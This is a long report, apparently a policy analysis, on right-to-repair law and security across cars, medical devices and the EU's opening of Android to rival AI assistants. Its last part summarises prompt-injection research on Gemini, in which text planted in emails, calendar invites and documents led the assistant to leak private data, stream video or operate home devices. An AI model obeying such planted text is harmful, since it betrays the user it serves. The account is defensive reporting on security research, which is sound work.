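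These findings concern what the carmakers had proved, not whether an open platform would be secure. A court could uphold the law without deciding that question. The Alliance told WBUR (2025) that the decision "will introduce potential security risks to our customers and their vehicles", and later appealed.

Three judges of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the case on 3 February 2026. The Alliance argued that disabling telematics should not count as compliance, because it amounts to leaving the market for connected cars. It said the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments in other contexts. The reasoning is that a company can nearly always escape a clash between two laws by giving up the product, so if that counted as compliance, federal law would rarely override a state's. One judge called this "a very good point" and said she was "troubled" by the result,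 Bigelow reports. Other members of the panel noted that makers could still sell cars without telematics in Massachusetts, but also that NHTSA considers telematics important to safety.

The judges urged the two sides to try mediation with carmakers and repairers present, and to look for a technical solution. The Massachusetts Attorney General's office declined on 25 February, writing that it could not amend the statute and that mediation would be "unproductive and dilatory". The office could not amend the statute, but in 2023 it had reached an understanding with NHTSA without any amendment, by explaining what would satisfy the law. After five years of delay, the state may have had little interest in more talks, especially since it was defending a judgment in its favour.

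The appeal was undecided on 24 August 2026, and no news of a ruling had appeared by early December. An owner or garage "denied access" to a car's mechanical data can sue for triple damages or $10,000 per denial, whichever is greater. Seyfarth points out that a garage may be able to get the same data by plugging a tool into the port, so even if the state wins, a court would have to decide whether the lack of wireless access counts as a denial.

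### Maine's second attempt

More than 84% of Maine voters approved a similar law in November 2023. Its drafters had changed some of the wording that carmakers objected to in Massachusetts. The platform has to be "owner-authorized" instead of "open", and a garage has access only during the repair or for a period the owner agrees to. The law also required the state's Attorney General to appoint an independent body to "manage cyber-secure access" to vehicle data, with members from carmakers, dealers, parts companies and garages.

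The Attorney General held off on appointing that body while a working group considered the body's role. The platform duty took effect on 5 January 2025 anyway, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued that month, arguing that makers could not comply with the law because the body central to it did not exist. The same argument was made in Massachusetts, but the facts support it better in Maine, where the law required the state itself to create the missing body.

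The working group included the Alliance, Tesla, garages, parts companies, a dealer and two civil liberties organisations. It met ten times and unanimously recommended that the independent body should not control vehicle data. Each maker should instead decide how to provide access and remain responsible for privacy and cybersecurity, according to *Testimony in Support of L.D. 2211* by Chris Taub, Maine's Chief Deputy Attorney General, who co-chaired the group. Repairers thus accepted an arrangement that leaves carmakers in control of access, apparently because the law would still require them to provide it.

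Turning this into a statute took two attempts. In January 2026, Governor Janet Mills vetoed LD 1228, which would have let makers determine how they provide telematics data, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Rights Reversal*. In April she signed LD 2211, under which, in Taub's words, "manufacturers can decide for themselves how to provide direct access". Although the two descriptions sound alike, LD 2211 keeps the duty to let owners and their garages both receive data and send commands, up to the level of access the maker gives its authorised shops.

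LD 2211 moved the platform deadline to 1 September 2027 and created a Motor Vehicle Right to Repair Commission. The commission monitors compliance, tries to resolve complaints, recommends good practice and reports to the legislature each year. It cannot make rules or punish anyone, but the Attorney General can seek court orders and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. In August 2026 the Alliance told the federal court in Maine that it would file an amended complaint by 2 October.

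Tying garages' access to dealers' access helps security. A maker that thinks remote commands are too dangerous for independent garages could withhold them only if it also withheld them from its dealers, which would give it a reason to ask whether dealers need them. This arrangement also avoids creating a single statewide access point for attackers to target.

A Bluetooth link that satisfied both Massachusetts and NHTSA could still fall short in Maine. Taub describes Maine's telematics access as working "remotely and without the physical presence of the vehicle", which Bluetooth would not allow.

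### Congress removes wireless access

The REPAIR Act, introduced in Congress in February 2025, would have given owners and their chosen garages the data that dealers get, including data sent over "any telematics system". At a House hearing in January 2026, industry groups said it would weaken safety and expose sensitive driver data, according to S&P Global's *Automotive industry debates REPAIR and SAFE acts in US House subcommittee hearing* (2026). In May the House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced a version without the wireless provisions, which would instead write existing agreements between carmakers and repairers into law and have the FTC enforce them.

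The Alliance signed the newest of those agreements with two repair trade associations in 2023. Makers promise not to use telematics to avoid their commitments. They must share data they send wirelessly to their dealers if a repair needs it and no other tool supplies it. The agreement does not give garages a live data feed. The signatories also promised to work together against conflicting state laws, so independent repairers are not all on the same side of this dispute.

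The committee's version is the cautious choice for security because mechanics would mostly work through the port, with the car in front of them. Carmakers would keep the wireless channel, which would give them the first chance to contact the customer. Wiens and colleagues also warn that carmakers could use that channel to decide remotely whether a replacement part is allowed to work.

### One system or ten

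To weigh the carmakers' warning about a common system, suppose ten makers have a million connected cars each, and an attacker has a 2% chance per year of taking over each maker's system and reaching every car on it. These numbers are invented. Each maker would then have an average of 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 cars affected per year, or 200,000 across all ten.

If all ten million cars instead share one system with the same 2% risk, the expected number of cars an attacker reaches in a year is 0.02 × 10,000,000, which is again 200,000. But the shared system has a 2% chance each year of a break-in that reaches all ten million cars. If break-ins at separate systems are independent of each other, the chance that all ten makers have one in the same year is effectively zero (0.02¹⁰). They would be more frequent, with an 18% chance that at least one maker has a break-in during the year, but usually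 only one maker would be affected.

Campaigners would reply that more people would examine a shared system, and that its owners could afford better engineers than a small carmaker can. If the extra scrutiny cut the yearly risk to 0.5%, the expected number of cars affected would fall to 50,000.

| Arrangement | Chance of any break-in in a year | Expected cars affected per year | Chance of losing all ten million |
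|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate systems, 2% risk each | 18% | 200,000 | Effectively zero |
| One shared system, 2% risk | 2% | 200,000 | 2% |
| One shared system, 0.5% risk | 0.5% | 50,000 | 0.5% |

Expected losses in the third row are a quarter of those in the first, but a regulator could still reasonably prefer the first. Ten million cars stopping on the same day would block roads and overwhelm emergency services in a way that ten separate incidents, years apart, would not.

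Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of cars affected at once, and a million cars count as one unit of harm. Ten separate systems then produce an expected harm of 0.236 units a year. The shared system at 0.5% produces 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, about twice as much. It would break even at a yearly risk of about 0.24%, less than an eighth of the risk of each separate system. Nobody knows how harm actually grows with the number of cars, but the argument for sharing gets weaker as mass failures get disproportionately worse.

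The example also assumes that separate systems fail independently. Carmakers buy components from the same suppliers, and in 2026 two carmakers were found to have made the same mistake with administrator credentials, so the chance that several makers fail together is higher than in the table. Attackers also choose their targets, and a system that opens ten million cars is worth more effort than one that opens a million, which could cancel some of the benefit of scrutiny.

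A more serious omission is that the repair laws do not replace makers' own systems, which dealers and staff would keep using alongside the shared one. Each car would then face both the 2% risk and the 0.5% risk, raising the expected number affected to about 249,000. Better scrutiny of the new system would not lower that total unless it also improved the old ones.

The statutes also require less than the single common platform carmakers describe. Both states require each manufacturer to standardise its platform across its own makes and models, so ten companies could build ten platforms. In Massachusetts, the only part that must be common to all makes is any system for authorising users. A breach of that system would still be dangerous, but engineers can limit the damage, for instance with the short-lived, single-car credentials that the new EU rules allow.

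Finally, the example treats a stolen fault code and a disabled brake as the same event, and ignores how quickly the flaw is repaired. Subaru fixed its website far faster than the company behind KARR fixed its device. A shared system with one competent operator might recover faster than ten carmakers of varying competence, but a slow operator would leave all ten million cars exposed.

### Recalibrating driver assistance

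Driver assistance is the AI that independent garages deal with most often, and servicing it requires much less access than a remote platform would provide. Its software looks for lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians in images from a camera behind the windscreen, and it must know exactly where the camera points to work out where they are on the road. Replacing the windscreen can change the camera's angle slightly. An error of one degree shifts the calculated position of an object 50 metres ahead by nearly 90 centimetres, about a quarter of the width of an American traffic lane. The car may then brake for a vehicle in the next lane, or fail to brake for one in its own.

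To recalibrate the camera, a technician typically parks the car on a level floor and sets up a printed target at a distance the maker specifies. The technician then uses a diagnostic tool to start the calibration routine on the camera's computer, which compares where the target appears with where it should appear and stores the correction. Some cars need a drive at a steady speed on a road with clear markings, either in addition to this procedure or instead of it.

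The garage therefore needs the maker's measurements and instructions, the right targets, and permission to send a small set of commands through the port. It does not need a wireless platform, because the car is already in the workshop. Wiens and colleagues found that many shops lack brand-specific equipment, which a right to data alone would not supply. Speaking for the Auto Care Association before a House subcommittee, Hanvey (2026) supported a separate bill, the ADAS Functionality and Integrity Act, which would give independent businesses the information they need to calibrate these systems safely after someone modifies a car.

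A malicious technician could miscalibrate a camera on purpose, but only one car at a time, and would probably leave a record. An honest technician using the wrong target or working on an uneven floor seems the more likely danger, and proper equipment and instructions reduce that risk. A secure gateway that requires the garage to identify itself would help an investigator afterwards but would not detect the mistake.

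Recalibration confirms that the camera is aimed as the software requires, but it does not test whether the software recognises a cyclist at dusk, so it is not an independent check on the AI. A garage could find some gross failures on a test drive. Measuring how often the system misses cyclists would require many controlled trials or the maker's own records from cars on the road, and calibration access provides neither.

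## Whether outside repair of medical devices has harmed security or patients

Outside firms have repaired American hospitals' scanners, ventilators and infusion pumps for decades, so this trade has a track record that the open car platform lacks. In 2017 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to examine the trade. FDA's *Report on the Quality, Safety, and Effectiveness of Servicing of Medical Devices* (2018) covers thousands of reported malfunctions, but few of the descriptions include enough detail to attribute the malfunction to the repair.

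### Why hospitals hire outsiders and makers lock them out

Hospitals told the FDA that they choose a service firm for its quality, cost and speed. An outside firm can service machines from many makers under one contract, often with a technician on site. At an FDA workshop in October 2016, hospital engineers described urgent repairs made while patients were receiving care, and said some makers had refused to supply manuals or training. A lack of training can be as much of a barrier as software. According to 24x7's *US Copyright Office Opens Petitions for DMCA Exemptions*, Terumo Cardiovascular is ending the classes that certify people to maintain one of its heart-lung machines.

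The FDA estimated that between 16,520 and 20,830 US firms service medical devices. It found 4,791 in a business database, but the database contained only 34 of 130 known servicers, so the FDA scaled the count up. Because that check was so small, the true number could easily lie outside the range.

Makers lock service software partly because it can change how a machine behaves as well as test it. Security specialists call this privileged access, meaning permission to do things that ordinary users cannot. Peter Weems of the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance (MITA), which represents scanner makers, told the workshop that makers also lock it because poor repairs could hurt patients, interfere with later upgrades and expose the maker to liability claims. Makers sell repairs themselves, and their trade associations later complained in court about revenue lost to independent firms.

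### What the FDA found in 2018

The FDA searched its public database of device problems for reports from March 1992 to June 2017 that mentioned third-party repair. It found 4,301, of which 3,791 were malfunctions, 294 were serious injuries and 40 were deaths. Only three of the death reports contained enough detail to conclude that servicing had caused or contributed to the death. Two of those who died were service engineers, one working on a CT scanner and the other on an MRI scanner. The third person died after someone incorrectly reinstalled a rail for a patient lift.

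In a fourth case a camera fell on a patient, but the FDA classed that machine as remanufactured. Servicing returns a device to its original specifications, while remanufacturing significantly changes its performance, safety specifications or intended use. The FDA regulates remanufacturers as manufacturers. It found that most of the complaints and reports of harm from "servicing" were really about remanufacturing.

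Other evidence pointed the same way. ECRI Institute searched 2.1 million of the FDA's reports from 2006 to 2015 and found 86 in which servicing, repair or maintenance appeared to be the problem. The FDA also reviewed 40 complaints of inadequate servicing, 29 against manufacturers and 10 against independent firms. One of the 10 reported injuries to two patients after a firm allegedly repaired an infusion pump with defective parts. A search of the medical literature found one relevant study, of powered wheelchairs, which did not record who had done the repairs.

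The FDA concluded that it could not tell whether servicing posed a widespread danger. It added that many manufacturers and outside firms do good work, that hospitals depend on the outside firms, and that the evidence did not justify new rules.

The FDA and ECRI figures cannot show whether manufacturers or outside repairers are safer. The FDA counted reports involving third-party repairs but did not count those involving manufacturers' own repairs, and nobody knows how many repairs each group does. ECRI's 86 reports are a tiny share of the total, but most reports leave out who last serviced the device and when. Manufacturers, who compete with independent repair firms, filed 4,240 of the 4,301 reports the FDA counted, and independent firms do not have to file any.

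AdvaMed, the main US trade association for device makers, told the workshop that this exemption from reporting hides harm. The FDA replied that requiring reports would probably not supply the missing information, because hospitals often fail to connect an accident with an earlier repair and keep poor service histories. The agency proposed instead that makers, hospitals and service firms pool their data on how many devices they service and how often something goes wrong.

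In March 2026 AdvaMed (2026) told Rhode Island legislators that the FDA had found more than 4,300 adverse events, including 40 deaths, "from devices repaired by unauthorized third-party providers". The numbers are right, but the wording implies that the repairs were to blame, and the FDA could not establish that for the great majority of the deaths and serious injuries. The FDA's report does not prove that outside repair is safe either.

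### Cybersecurity

The 2018 report describes no cyberattack that came through a service firm, but it warns of the risk and says that many manufacturers, hospitals and independent firms lacked the expertise to manage it.

The FDA returned to the subject in *Strengthening Cybersecurity Practices Associated with Servicing of Medical Devices* (2021), a discussion paper that sought comments and set no rules. The agency expected makers to limit privileged access, whoever does the servicing, but did not want them to use security to keep outside servicers out. It noted that some makers already design devices that outsiders can service securely.

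The FDA also thought that servicers could improve security, because they may notice a flaw or an attack before the maker does and they install many of the maker's patches. This supports the campaigners' argument about patches, but the FDA did not say how many flaws servicers had found.

As with other connected products, repair can also keep an insecure device in use. Hospitals, particularly in rural and poorer areas, may rely on a machine after its maker stops supporting it. They must then choose between losing a useful machine and keeping one that becomes easier to attack.

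### The copyright exemption

In October 2021 the Librarian of Congress adopted the Section 1201 exemption for medical devices. It applies only when bypassing the lock is "a necessary step" in the work. TechNation reported that opponents had argued the exemption would endanger patients and create cybersecurity risks.

The FDA disagreed in a letter to the Copyright Office that August, and repeated its view three years later in its *Proposed Renewal of 17 U.S.C. 1201 Exemption* (2024). It wrote that bypassing locks solely for repair would not "necessarily and materially jeopardize" safety with respect to cybersecurity. That wording leaves room for some harm in some cases. The FDA supported the exemption only for restoring devices, not for modifying them in ways that significantly change their performance or safety.

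When the exemption came up for renewal in 2024, MITA argued that it directly conflicted with congressional and FDA policy on device cybersecurity. AdvaMed made similar arguments in a late filing. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) answered that its job is to weigh copyright questions and that it generally leaves other regulation aside. It added that the opponents had ignored the FDA's own statements and that the exemption does not excuse anyone from obeying other laws. The Librarian of Congress renewed the exemption that October.

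The answer is sound under copyright law, but it settles little about safety. The Copyright Office relied on the FDA, whose 2021 letter relied on the 2018 report, which had found too little evidence to judge. The "other laws" also provide less protection than they seem to, because the FDA generally does not enforce its device requirements against independent firms that only do servicing, as Morgan Lewis' *FDA Clarifies Distinction Between Device Remanufacturing and Servicing in Final Guidance* (2024) explains. Hospitals must maintain their equipment safely to receive Medicare payments, however, so the firms they hire face some indirect supervision.

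### What the courts decided

MITA and AdvaMed sued in February 2022. A district judge dismissed the case in 2023, finding that the Library of Congress was immune from this kind of claim. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed that ruling on 7 June 2024 and opened the exemption to court review. WilmerHale's *Copyright Development*, a law firm's summary, says device companies "must" make their code accessible to outsiders. That overstates the rule, which permits access but does not require companies to provide it.

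Judge Beryl Howell upheld the exemption in July 2025, praising the Library's "thorough and well-reasoned explanations", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anti-Hacking Exemption for Medical Device Repair Upheld Again* (2025). The associations appealed again and lost on 1 September 2026, in an opinion by Judge Julianna Michelle Childs (reproduced by LAW.co, 2026). The question was whether the Librarian had acted reasonably in treating repair as fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission.

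The court accepted the Librarian's reasoning on all four factors of the fair use test. Repairers use the software for a new purpose, to make a broken machine work again. The software is functional, not artistic, and repairers copy only what they need for the repair. Repair does not harm the market for the software, because makers sell it with the machine. Makers may lose repair work to independent firms, but copyright does not protect them from that kind of loss.

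The associations also argued that makers license separate software made only for repair, so an outsider who uses it for repair is doing nothing new with it. The court rejected this argument because the associations had given the Librarian no evidence that such software was distinct. Better evidence could therefore produce a different result, and the next round of exemptions has already begun. TriMedx, a large service firm, has filed a *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, and iFixit has also asked for renewal. On 6 October 2026 AdvaMed announced its opposition, citing new evidence from manufacturers.

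The judges did not consider whether outside repair is safe or secure. If the associations had won, independent firms would have lost their legal protection for copyright reasons, regardless of their safety record.

### Insulin pumps

Patients and potential attackers could use the same weakness in insulin pumps. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body, and too much or too little can kill them. Many wear a pump that delivers it and a sensor that tracks their blood sugar. Before September 2016, the FDA had not approved any product that linked the two to raise and lower the dose automatically, so some patients built their own. Dana Lewis, who has diabetes, and Scott Leibrand published their design, OpenAPS, in 2015. A small computer read the sensor, worked out the dose and sent instructions to the pump by radio.

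The design needed a pump that would accept commands from a computer not supplied by the pump's maker. Some older Medtronic pumps did, because they did not properly check where commands came from. Newer models rejected such commands, so patients looked for second-hand older pumps.

On 27 June 2019 the FDA warned that someone nearby could exploit a weakness in Medtronic's MiniMed 508 and Paradigm insulin pumps to change their settings. An attacker could deliver too much insulin, causing dangerously low blood sugar, or stop the supply. Medtronic recalled the pumps and offered patients newer models because it could not fix the weakness with a software update. About 4,000 people in the United States may have been using the recalled pumps. The FDA knew of no confirmed injury from such an attack, although an overdose caused by an attacker could easily look like an ordinary dosing error.

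Patients appear to have gained a good deal from open-source insulin delivery systems. In *Real-World Use of Open Source Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2016), Lewis and Leibrand reported on 18 of the first 40 users, whose median time in the target blood sugar range rose from 58% to 81% of the day. These volunteers reported their own results. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence, from a randomised trial with 97 children and adults. Participants using an open-source system spent 14 percentage points more of the day in range, or more than three extra hours, than those who did not use one.

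Home-built systems also carry risks. In May 2019 the FDA warned against unauthorised diabetes devices after one patient had received an insulin overdose. Unlike the risk from remote commands to cars, this risk falls mostly on the person who chose it. The FDA used similar reasoning in its 2021 letter, which supported letting patients bypass locks to read data from their own devices because any effect on security would probably be limited to the patient's own device. The proposal did not cover sending doses.

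The trial used a newer pump from another maker, so patients could get the benefit without the Medtronic flaw if their pump accepted commands from a controller they had chosen. In February 2019, four months before the recall, the FDA had created a category for pumps designed to take commands from other companies' controllers over a secure connection. In January 2023 it cleared Tidepool Loop, a dosing app based on one of the patients' open-source projects. A pump that authenticates commands can accept its owner's controller and reject a stranger's, but patients had to wait years for an authorised version of what they had built.

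### When the device contains AI

A hospital's CT scanner may have software that flags possible strokes for a doctor to review first. An outside firm can rely on the Section 1201 exemption to repair the scanner. The AI model is harder to service because its performance depends on its software, the images it receives and the patients being scanned. The software may pass every diagnostic check and still miss more strokes than it did when it was new.

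The FDA's distinction between servicing and remanufacturing largely determines who may do which work on a medical device. The agency's guidance *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices*, finalised in May 2024, treats many changes to a device's software as likely remanufacturing, with exceptions for work such as installing the maker's updates and restoring its original software.

| Task | Likely status under FDA guidance | Who may do it |
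|---|---|---|
| Reinstall the maker's model after a disk failure | Servicing | The maker, the hospital or an outside firm that can obtain the software |
| Install an update the maker has authorised | Servicing | The same |
| Compare the model's answers with known diagnoses | Neither, because the device stays the same | Anyone with lawful access to the device and suitable scans |
| Retrain the model on the hospital's own scans | Remanufacturing, if performance changes significantly | A firm that takes on a manufacturer's legal duties |

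Even the first row can be difficult for an outside firm. Under the exemption, it may not keep extra copies of a device's software for use on other machines, so it cannot store a model from one hospital's scanner for a repair elsewhere. If the maker will not supply a copy, the firm may have permission to bypass the lock but no model to install.

The exemption for vehicles covers lawful modification as well as repair, but the one for medical devices does not cover modification. A hospital could not rely on it to get past a lock and retrain the stroke model, even if the model performed poorly on the hospital's patients. This limit reasonably protects against careless changes, since a model retrained on a few hundred local scans may get better at common cases and worse at rare ones. But it leaves the hospital dependent on the maker for a better model.

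A device's maker normally needs the FDA's permission before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022 it has been able to get permission in advance for specified changes, under a predetermined change control plan. The stroke software's maker, for example, might propose to retrain the model on images from new scanners, and state how it would test each version and what result would count as a pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release versions that meet it without a new application. Outside servicers have no role in drawing up the plan, though they may install the new versions.

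Cybersecurity law has also become stricter for makers. Since 29 March 2023, a maker applying to the FDA to sell a device that can connect to the internet must submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws and a list of the device's software components. It must also make patches available. These duties would have helped with the Medtronic pumps, but they apply to older devices still in hospitals and homes only if the maker seeks permission for a new version.

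None of these rules requires a service firm to test the AI model after a repair. Replacing a detector can subtly change the images that reach the model, particularly if the scanner and the AI come from different companies. A technician who restores the scanner to its specifications has done the job properly, and may not have access to the AI company's test data.

A hospital can run its own test by giving the model old scans with known diagnoses. If the software accepts stored images, the hospital doesn't have to bypass any locks, but it needs many cases. Suppose the maker says the model catches 90% of strokes, and in the hospital's test it catches 41 out of 50 (82%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 90%, so the hospital could not be confident that anything was wrong. If the model caught 410 out of 500, the range would narrow to about 78% to 85%,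 clearly below the claimed 90%. But if one scan in a hundred shows a stroke, the hospital would need about 50,000 scans to find 500 strokes.

Few hospitals could run that test quickly on their own, but a service firm that works for many hospitals could pool their results, with proper protection for patients' data. The repair exemption is poorly suited to this because it covers restoring machines, and the separate exemption for security research covers security flaws, not a device's failure to detect strokes. The FDA asked for public comment in September 2025 on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. Until it requires such measurements, the maker will usually have the most complete evidence.

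## Whether rival AI assistants can safely get deep access to phones

The European Commission's Android decision of 16 July 2026 lets other companies' AI assistants work as deeply inside a phone as Google's own, reading its contents and operating its apps. This goes further than a typical repair, since a firm that fixes a hospital scanner normally leaves the maker's AI unchanged. Google must provide the access free of charge, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. The Commission says around 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device.

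Rival assistants will not get most of this access until 2027, so there are no incidents to count yet. But Google's assistant, Gemini, already has much of it, and researchers have attacked Gemini repeatedly.

### One grocery order

The Commission sorts the 11 features into four groups. Invocation is how the user calls up the assistant, context is what the assistant can find out, actions are what it can do, and resources are the models and computing power it can use. If someone who is cooking asks a rival assistant to order everything on a shopping list, reading the list falls under context and placing the order falls under actions.

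A cook with flour-covered hands can call an assistant by saying a wake word, which always-on hotword detection lets the phone hear even when the screen is off. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, explains that Google does not let other companies use the dedicated chip that listens for the word. The cook could also hold down the home button, which would send the assistant whatever is on the screen, such as a recipe. A hijacked assistant could record when nobody has spoken the wake word, and accidental recording is the first risk that Apple lists in its response to the draft measures. The home button creates a different risk, because whoever wrote the recipe page may have planted text for the assistant to read.

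The assistant finds the shopping list through centralised access to app data, which lets it search what many apps have stored on the phone without going to each one in turn. Today only the user's default assistant can do this. Context-aware intelligence would let the assistant offer to place the order before the cook asks, perhaps because a friend has just written to say they are coming to dinner. Ambient data, the live feed from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers, would let it look into the fridge. This group of features would be the most useful to a spy, because a hijacked assistant could search the stored data for bank letters, listen to the room, or display a false message from the supermarket just when the cook expects a real one.

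Structured on-device integration lets an assistant perform tasks that an app's developer has chosen to offer, such as "create a note". An attacker who controlled the assistant could use only those tasks, though they may include sending messages in the user's name. If an app offers no such tasks, the assistant can fall back on screen automation and work through the app as a person would. An attacker could then do almost anything the user could do by hand, such as changing the delivery address in a supermarket app or opening a different app. The user, who may be using the phone for something else, might not notice. System integration lets the assistant change the phone's settings. The assistant might silence the phone during dinner, and an attacker might silence it while the bank was sending an alert.

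The three features for resources do less harm by themselves. The assistant can use Google's on-device models, such as Gemini Nano, or install its own, to read the list without sending it to a server. Background execution keeps the order going after the phone locks, which would also give a hijacker more time. Developers will be able to share their own on-device models with other apps, so a tampered model could give bad answers in apps whose users never chose that assistant.

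### Attacks on Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), the security researchers Nassi, Cohen and Yair tested Gemini on the web and on phones, as well as the older Google Assistant. They planted text in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, which a stranger can send to anyone, and the assistant read it when the user asked an ordinary question. Some of the 14 attacks they demonstrated only affected the conversation, for example by making Gemini give false information. Others made the assistant leak private data, stream video of the user or operate devices in the user's home. Some attacks spread from Gemini to other apps on the phone, and the Android decision gives rival assistants this kind of access.

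Nassi, Cohen and Yair rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical risk. The rating combines how likely and how harmful they judged each threat to be, so it doesn't mean that 73% of attempts succeed. After they reported the flaws, Google added defences, and they rated the remaining risk between very low and medium.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Shi, Lin, Song and colleagues at Google DeepMind built automated attackers that kept rewriting the planted text until it made a simulated assistant send out the user's private information. Several defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks did much worse once the attacker could adapt. Training Gemini on such attacks made it more resistant, but not immune. The researchers also warned that a more capable model is not necessarily more secure.

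In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported another attack through a calendar invitation, in *Weaponizing Calendar Invites*. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini copied details of private meetings into a new calendar entry, which the attacker could read in some workplaces. The attack worked even though Google had strengthened its defences months earlier in response to the first researchers' findings. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it.

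All these attacks came from people looking for flaws, so they show that hijacking is possible but not how often it happens to ordinary users. The attacks also targeted only Google's products. No rival has had the same access as Gemini, so nobody has compared the two on equal terms.

### What opening access adds

Researchers hijacked Gemini before any rival had the same access, so the Commission's decision did not create the weakness, but it could increase the number of hijackings. Replacing Gemini with another assistant may raise or lower a user's risk, while using both gives an attacker two assistants to trick. If each had a hypothetical 2% chance of being hijacked in a year, independently of the other, the chance that at least one would be hijacked is just under 4%. The Commission wants people to be able to use both, since Google may not reserve the features for the default assistant, and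 from 2028 several assistants must be able to listen for their wake words at once.

The Gemini studies did not examine the danger of a criminal publishing a malicious assistant. Checking the developer's identity would help against that, but it would do little about prompt injection, which affects assistants from well-known companies with good intentions, including Google.

Having more assistants might limit the damage from any one attack. Planted text that works on Gemini may fail on a competitor's model, so a single message sent to millions of people would hijack fewer of their assistants. Without rivals, the assistants on both iPhones and Android phones may depend on Gemini, because Apple's next models will be based on it, as Scott Morton reports. But rival models may share weaknesses, and nobody has measured how much variety would help.

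Android itself could provide some protection, whichever assistant the user picks, by asking the user to confirm a payment or a message to someone new. In the grocery example, the cook would see the address and the total, and could stop a hijacked order. The decision bars Google from creating extra friction for rivals, but a confirmation that also applied to Gemini would presumably be lawful. People do approve things without reading them, so this would catch only some attacks.

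### From the April draft to the final text

The European Commission published draft measures on 27 April 2026 and took comments until 13 May (*Commission seeks feedback on measures to ensure interoperability with Google's Android*, 2026). The final text gives Google more time and more control than the draft did.

| Point | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 13 | 11 by the Commission's count, 12 by Wolters Kluwer's |
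| Admission of assistants | Google could set eligibility criteria, with neutral third parties doing any vetting | Google may require certification for five restricted features |
| Main deadline | 1 January 2027 | 1 August 2027 |
| Wake words | 1 January 2027, or 1 July 2027 for words the user chooses | 1 August 2027, or 1 August 2028 for several assistants listening at once |
| Google's progress reports | Public versions of all of them | Public version of the final report on each feature, and of the others if the Commission asks |

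The fall from 13 features to 11 is smaller than it looks. The draft listed proactive suggestions and integration with Google's own services as separate features. The European Commission now describes suggestions under context-aware intelligence, and access to Gmail, Calendar, Maps and other Google apps under structured on-device integration.

The five restricted features are centralised access to app data, context-aware intelligence, structured on-device integration, screen automation and system integration. In the grocery order, an assistant without a certificate could detect the wake word and read the screen, but could not search for the list or place the order. Google's criteria must be objective and non-discriminatory, and it may not add commercial requirements.

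According to the Wolters Kluwer commentary, the criteria cover the assistant's abilities, the risks of its model and the developer's reliability. The assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and the developer must show that it keeps up with newly discovered AI weaknesses. A tester could not apply either requirement directly, so much depends on the terms Google writes. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027, and none had appeared by early December 2026. By 1 May, it must publish final terms and start taking applications. Each assessment may take up to four weeks, so a developer that applied on 1 May would have an answer by 29 May, leaving about nine weeks to correct a failure and reapply before 1 August.

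A certifier could test for prompt injection directly. If an assistant resisted all 300 planted instructions in a test, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. At that rate, if a million users each came across one such instruction in a year, there would be 10,000 hijackings. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test, and the DeepMind researchers found that attackers who adapt do better. A company can also replace the model on its servers the week after it receives a certificate, so the terms will need to say when an assistant must be tested again.

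### What certification leaves out

Ambient data is not on the restricted list, so an assistant needs only the user's consent to monitor the screen and microphone, although it needs a certificate to dim the screen. Google's security team has objected to this. In the Commission's favour, ordinary Android apps can already ask to use the microphone and camera, and rivals must meet the same consent conditions as Google.

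The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in 2025 that an AI agent can be tricked into leaking data when it has access to private information, exposure to text written by strangers and a way to send information out. An assistant that reads the screen and has an internet connection meets all three conditions. Certification is therefore better suited to stopping a hijacked assistant from ordering things or changing settings than to stopping it from leaking what it sees. Users can also bypass certification, which was Google's other objection.

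Critics disagree about how much power Google keeps. Google may set conditions for the restricted features, so Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a post on a technology blog, is wrong about those features when it claims that Google may apply no oversight to other companies' assistants. The post also warns that an app such as Slack would have to share its content with every assistant or none, rather than with Gemini alone. The Commission's description is unclear about this. It refers to data that apps and users "have chosen to share with other AI assistants", which could mean all other assistants or only the ones the app picked. The difference matters to an employer that has checked the security of only one assistant.

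Google's complaint that outside certifiers can admit assistants without its oversight is only partly true. Certifiers do not need Google's agreement for each admission, but according to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals.

Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if there is a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause serious and immediate harm to users. The commentary criticises this wording because it does not state how strong the evidence must be, and notes that Google's automated tools for detecting harmful apps have raised false alarms before. The wording also seems to fit a dishonest developer better than an honest one with an unrepaired flaw, because a flaw may not count as a "practice". Google might then have to revoke the honest developer's certificate instead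 of suspending it. The EU's new rules on car gateways handle suspensions better because a national authority reviews the carmaker's decision within ten days.

### The Apple decision of 2025

On 19 March 2025 the Commission told Apple how to open iOS to other companies' connected devices, such as smartwatches and headphones. It applied the same article of the Digital Markets Act as in the Android case, but was much stricter about letting the gatekeeper control access. Deciding which companies benefit "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper", the Commission wrote, as quoted by Wolters Kluwer. It also rejected the argument that outsiders deserve less trust because they are outsiders, since only the gatekeeper judges trust and nobody else can verify that judgement.

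That decision also read the law's exception narrowly. Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of the operating system and its features. According to the Commission, legislators considered adding cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for limiting access but decided against it. Yet several of the Android criteria concern a developer's security practices, which comes close to a test of whether Google can trust the company.

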